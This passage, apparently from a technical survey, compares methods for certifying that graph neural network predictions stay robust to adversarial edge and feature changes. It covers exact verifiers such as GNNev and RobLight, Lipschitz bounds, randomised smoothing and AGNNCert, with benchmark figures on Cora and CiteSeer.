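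If the attacker has a separate budget at each node, the best choice at a node is the set of edges that lowers the average most. Lowering one node's lead can never raise another's, so a single altered graph is the worst case for every node at once. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, in which the action chosen in each state determines what happens next. Bojchevski and Günnemann solve it by policy iteration, computing all leads for the current graph, changing the most harmful edges at every node, and repeating until the graph stops changing.

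The result is exact, including the effect of the degrees. Certifying every node takes one run per ordered pair of classes, so a graph with seven classes needs at most 49 runs. But if the attacker also has a global budget, edits at different nodes share that budget and the problem becomes NP-hard. Bojchevski and Günnemann then relax the problem and obtain only a lower bound on the margin.

Their certificate does not apply to a standard GCN. It applies to a modified PageRank network, in which they replaced the symmetric normalisation with one that divides only by the node's own degree. They report similar accuracy for the modified network.

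### Exact verifiers for message-passing networks

An exact verifier either proves that a prediction is robust or returns an attack. Mixed-integer programming does this by writing the whole network as equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each edge the attacker may change. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that change the prediction.

How long this takes depends on how tightly one can bound each variable in advance. Hojny and colleagues (2024) obtained tighter bounds for networks that sum the vectors of each node's neighbours by taking the attacker's budget into account. Suppose a node has five neighbours whose values are all at least 1. If all five edges could be deleted, the sum could be as low as 0, but with a budget of two deletions it is at least 3. For node classification, their tool, SCIP-MPNN, covers only edge deletions and compares the predicted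 class with one fixed rival.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extends this approach to networks that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours. Its tool, GNNev, checks all rival classes and handles edge additions and feature changes. For the mean, GNNev encodes normalisation exactly by treating each node's degree as a variable and requiring that the degree times the mean equal the sum.

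Accounting for the budget again tightens the bounds. Suppose a node has three neighbours whose values are at least 0, 2 and 3, and two possible new neighbours whose values are at least −3 and −2. If the attacker can change one edge, the mean of the neighbours' values is at least (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5. A simpler bound that ignores the budget gives −1.67.

GNNev first describes only the last layer and uses the bounds for the earlier layers. If no attack is possible even under this incomplete description, the node is robust and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, it adds earlier layers one at a time. For three-layer networks with sum aggregation and a budget of two deletions, it took at most 40 seconds per node on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer.

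Because the verifier returns real attacks, it also shows where a network is fragile. In a graph of Amazon users, Liu and colleagues allowed only the length of a username to change, between 1 and 10 characters. These changes flipped a mean-aggregation network's predictions for 29.1% of the tested nodes.

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, do without the general-purpose solver. Their tool, RobLight, starts with every edge the attacker can change undecided and applies two quick tests. It runs the network on the graph closest to the original, which may reveal an attack. It also computes lower and upper bounds on the scores over all ways of deciding the edges, which may show that no attack exists. If neither test gives an answer, RobLight picks an undecided edge and repeats the tests once with the edge present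 and once with it absent.

The order of operations in the second test matters. Suppose an undecided neighbour has the vector (1, 1) and the next step subtracts the second entry from the first. Bounding each entry separately gives both a range of 0 to 1, so the difference seems to range from −1 to 1. With the subtraction done first, the neighbour contributes 1 − 1 = 0 whether or not the edge exists.

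On Cora with sum aggregation, the number of graphs or partial graphs tested grew roughly as 2^(0.29n), where n is the number of edges the attacker could change. For 40 edges, that is about 4,000 tests instead of two trillion.

The next table gives results for four-layer networks with 32 hidden units per node on Cora. There were 10,832 tasks, one for each combination of paper and budget (1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions), with a time limit of 300 seconds. Each tool's average time includes only the tasks it solved.

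| Aggregation | Solved by RobLight | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,822 | 0.30 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |
| Maximum | 10,754 | 1.06 s | 7,092 | 93.6 s |
| Mean | 10,830 | 0.16 s | 7,473 | 24.0 s |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster, but point out that it handles only edge changes and, unlike solvers for mixed-integer programs, does not produce a proof that a separate program could check. Such proofs would be useful because the version of SCIP-MPNN that uses the commercial solver Gurobi can report that no attack exists when there is one. Lu and colleagues avoided that version for this reason, but Liu and colleagues used it as their baseline.

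Exact verification is still limited to small networks. Lu and colleagues know of no tool with reported results beyond four layers and 32 hidden units. Edge additions are also a problem, since Cora has about 3.7 million unlinked pairs of papers. Liu and colleagues allowed only a few sampled additions per node, and their guarantee doesn't cover any others. Lu and colleagues tested additions only for graph classification, on molecules and proteins, with budgets of up to five edges.

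### The structural Lipschitz bound on the same kind of network

RobLight can also find the largest number of deletions a prediction survives. In the four-layer network with mean aggregation, a single deletion could change the prediction for 535 of Cora's 2,708 papers, and eight searches ran out of time. The other 2,165 papers, or 80%, were safe against any single deletion.

The earlier Lipschitz bound for mean aggregation would do much worse. For k layers and a deleted edge at a node with m neighbours, it limits the change in a node's score vector to 2kxw/m, where x is the length of the longest feature vector and w is the product of the weight norms. To certify a prediction, the margin must exceed √2 times this value. If the network has no biases, the score vector is never longer than xw, so the margin is at most √2·xw. For such a network, the bound can certify a prediction against this deletion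 only if m is greater than 2k.

For a four-layer network, this bound therefore cannot certify a prediction if the attacker may delete an edge at a node with eight or fewer neighbours. Training cannot change this, because larger weights raise the bound and the maximum margin by the same factor. In Lu and colleagues' version of Cora, papers have two incoming links on average.

The bound above leaves out the separate weight matrix that their networks apply to each node's own vector. If this matrix and the one for the neighbours have equal norms in every layer, a similar calculation requires m to be greater than 4, which is still too many for most papers. Biases could allow larger margins, and a bound that followed the walks from the deleted edge to the certified node would be tighter. Feature changes face no comparable obstacle, since small enough ones always fit inside the radius of a node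 with a positive margin.

### Certifying a vote instead of the network

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the graph. Its proof treats the network as a black box, so it holds regardless of attention, normalisation or depth. However, the certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the network's prediction on the original graph.

Suppose the noise flips each possible link with probability 0.2, and the classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies to class A. An attacker then flips one link. In 20% of the original graph's copies, the noise had flipped that link. In the worst case, all the copies not assigned to A are in this group, so half of the group is assigned to A. After the attack, copies with the link in the same state as in this group make up 80% of the total and contribute 40 percentage points to A's share. The other 20% are all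 assigned to A, which brings its share to at least 60%, so A remains the majority class.

On Cora, however, this noise would add about 730,000 random links to a graph that has 5,429. The sparsity-aware method that Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann developed in 2020 avoids this by using separate probabilities for additions and deletions. If the noise deletes each link with probability 0.6 and adds each missing one with probability 0.0001, it adds only about 370 links. If A gets 90% of the votes, the same argument certifies the prediction against three deletions or one addition. After three deletions, A would still have at least 54% of the votes.

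The true vote share is unknown, so one estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. Even if all 1,000 sampled copies vote for A, one can conclude only that its share is at least 99.5%, with 99% confidence. Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that smoothing against edge changes gave correct and certified predictions for 49% of test nodes on Cora, for up to 15 added or deleted edges.

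*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes a deterministic voting method. It assigns each edge to one of T subgraphs using a hash function, which turns the names of the edge's two nodes into a fixed number. The network makes one prediction on each subgraph, and each prediction counts as one vote. Adding or deleting an edge alters only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote. If class A has 60 votes and its strongest rival has 20, an attacker can switch 19 votes from A to the rival and A still wins by 41 to 39.

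An injected node with many edges could alter many subgraphs. A second version therefore splits each edge into two directed ones and puts all edges that leave a node into the same subgraph. A new node then changes at most one vote, however many edges it has. Li and Wang report that about 70% of nodes were correctly classified and certified against 200 arbitrary changes to edges, nodes and features, as were about 60% of graphs against 10 such changes. They also applied the method to an Amazon graph with two million nodes.

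These budgets are far larger than those of any method that certifies the original network, but each vote is based on a sparser graph. Certifying 200 changes requires a lead of more than 400 votes, and so more than 400 subgraphs. On a graph the size of Cora, each subgraph would contain about 13 edges, so around 99% of the papers would have no neighbours in it. Most votes would depend on a paper's own words alone. A classifier that ignored edges would be certifiably robust to any number of edge changes.

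### Certifying many nodes at once

Collective certificates require the attacker to use one altered graph against all nodes. Suppose a graph consists of 100 separate pairs of linked nodes, and it takes two flips within a pair to change its predictions. If the attacker can make ten flips, no node can be certified on its own. But ten flips can change the predictions of at most five pairs, so at least 190 of the 200 predictions are safe.

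In 2021, Schuchardt and colleagues used this locality to combine the certificates of individual nodes, which raised the average number of certifiable feature changes on CiteSeer from 7 to 351. Node-level Lipschitz bounds could be combined in the same way, because each depends only on changes within k steps of its node.

### Why the published numbers cannot be lined up

The table summarises the main differences between the methods.

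| Certificate | Guarantee | Model | Changes | Cost | Budget and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | deterministic | original | features; edges with a much looser bound | one run for all nodes, plus the weight norms | a radius proportional to the margin |
| Linear relaxation, 2019 | deterministic | original GCN | binary features | about one run per class for each node | 48 flips on average on PubMed |
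| Bilinear program, 2020 | deterministic | original GCN | edge deletions | a search for each node | up to twice the nodes of a linear relaxation |
| PageRank, 2019 | deterministic, exact for local budgets | PageRank networks | edges | one run per pair of classes for all nodes | any budget per node |
| GNNev, 2025 | deterministic, exact | original, with sum, maximum or mean | features and edges | 23 to 94 s per solved task on Cora | up to 10 deletions |
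| RobLight, 2025 | deterministic, exact | original, with sum, maximum or mean | edges | 0.2 to 1.1 s per solved task on Cora | up to 10 deletions |
| Smoothing, 2021 | probabilistic | vote over noisy copies | edges | many runs | 15 edges, 49% of Cora test nodes |
| AGNNCert, 2025 | deterministic | vote over subgraphs | edges, nodes and features | one run per subgraph | 200 changes, about 70% of nodes |

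Zügner and Günnemann's percentages count every node whose prediction is certified as stable, even if it is wrong, while certified accuracy counts only nodes whose prediction is also correct. On CiteSeer, their robust network had certificates for 76% of the nodes but classified only about 71% correctly, so at least about 5% of the nodes had wrong predictions that were certified.

Certificates also differ in what they count as an edge change. In a directed graph, deleting a link stops messages in one direction only. A budget of ten deletions is much weaker than one of ten arbitrary edits, since a paper with two links can lose only those two but could gain thousands. Robust training further complicates comparisons because it more than quadrupled the share of certified nodes on CiteSeer with the same certificate.

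A fair test would apply a Lipschitz certificate and a discrete-graph certificate to the same trained network and graph, with the same perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues compared their exact verifiers with other exact verifiers, and Zügner and Günnemann compared training methods, so their results do not show how many nodes a Lipschitz bound would have certified on the same networks. RobLight's exact radii would be a good reference for such a test, because they distinguish robust nodes that a bound fails to certify from nodes that no certificate could cover.

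### Where Lipschitz bounds keep an advantage

Lipschitz bounds take much less computation, since one run of the network gives every node's radius. At 0.3 seconds per paper, RobLight takes about 14 minutes to check all of Cora for one budget. GNNev would take more than 17 hours, even if it solved every task in its average time. When the graph grows, a GCN's feature bound stays valid, and getting the new margins only takes another run of the network.

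These bounds also suit continuous features, such as sensor readings, for which counting flips makes little sense. GNNev accepts a separate range for each feature, whereas a Lipschitz certificate limits the total change and allows small errors to be spread across nodes in any way within that limit.

A training penalty on the product bound depends only on the weights and takes the same amount of compute for any number of nodes. The linear relaxation is also differentiable, and its results make it the stronger choice for binary features, but it has to recompute the ranges of the hidden units for every batch of nodes. Exact verifiers are too slow to use in training. Checking all of Cora with RobLight after each of 1,000 epochs would take more than nine days, and a yes-or-no answer would provide no gradient.
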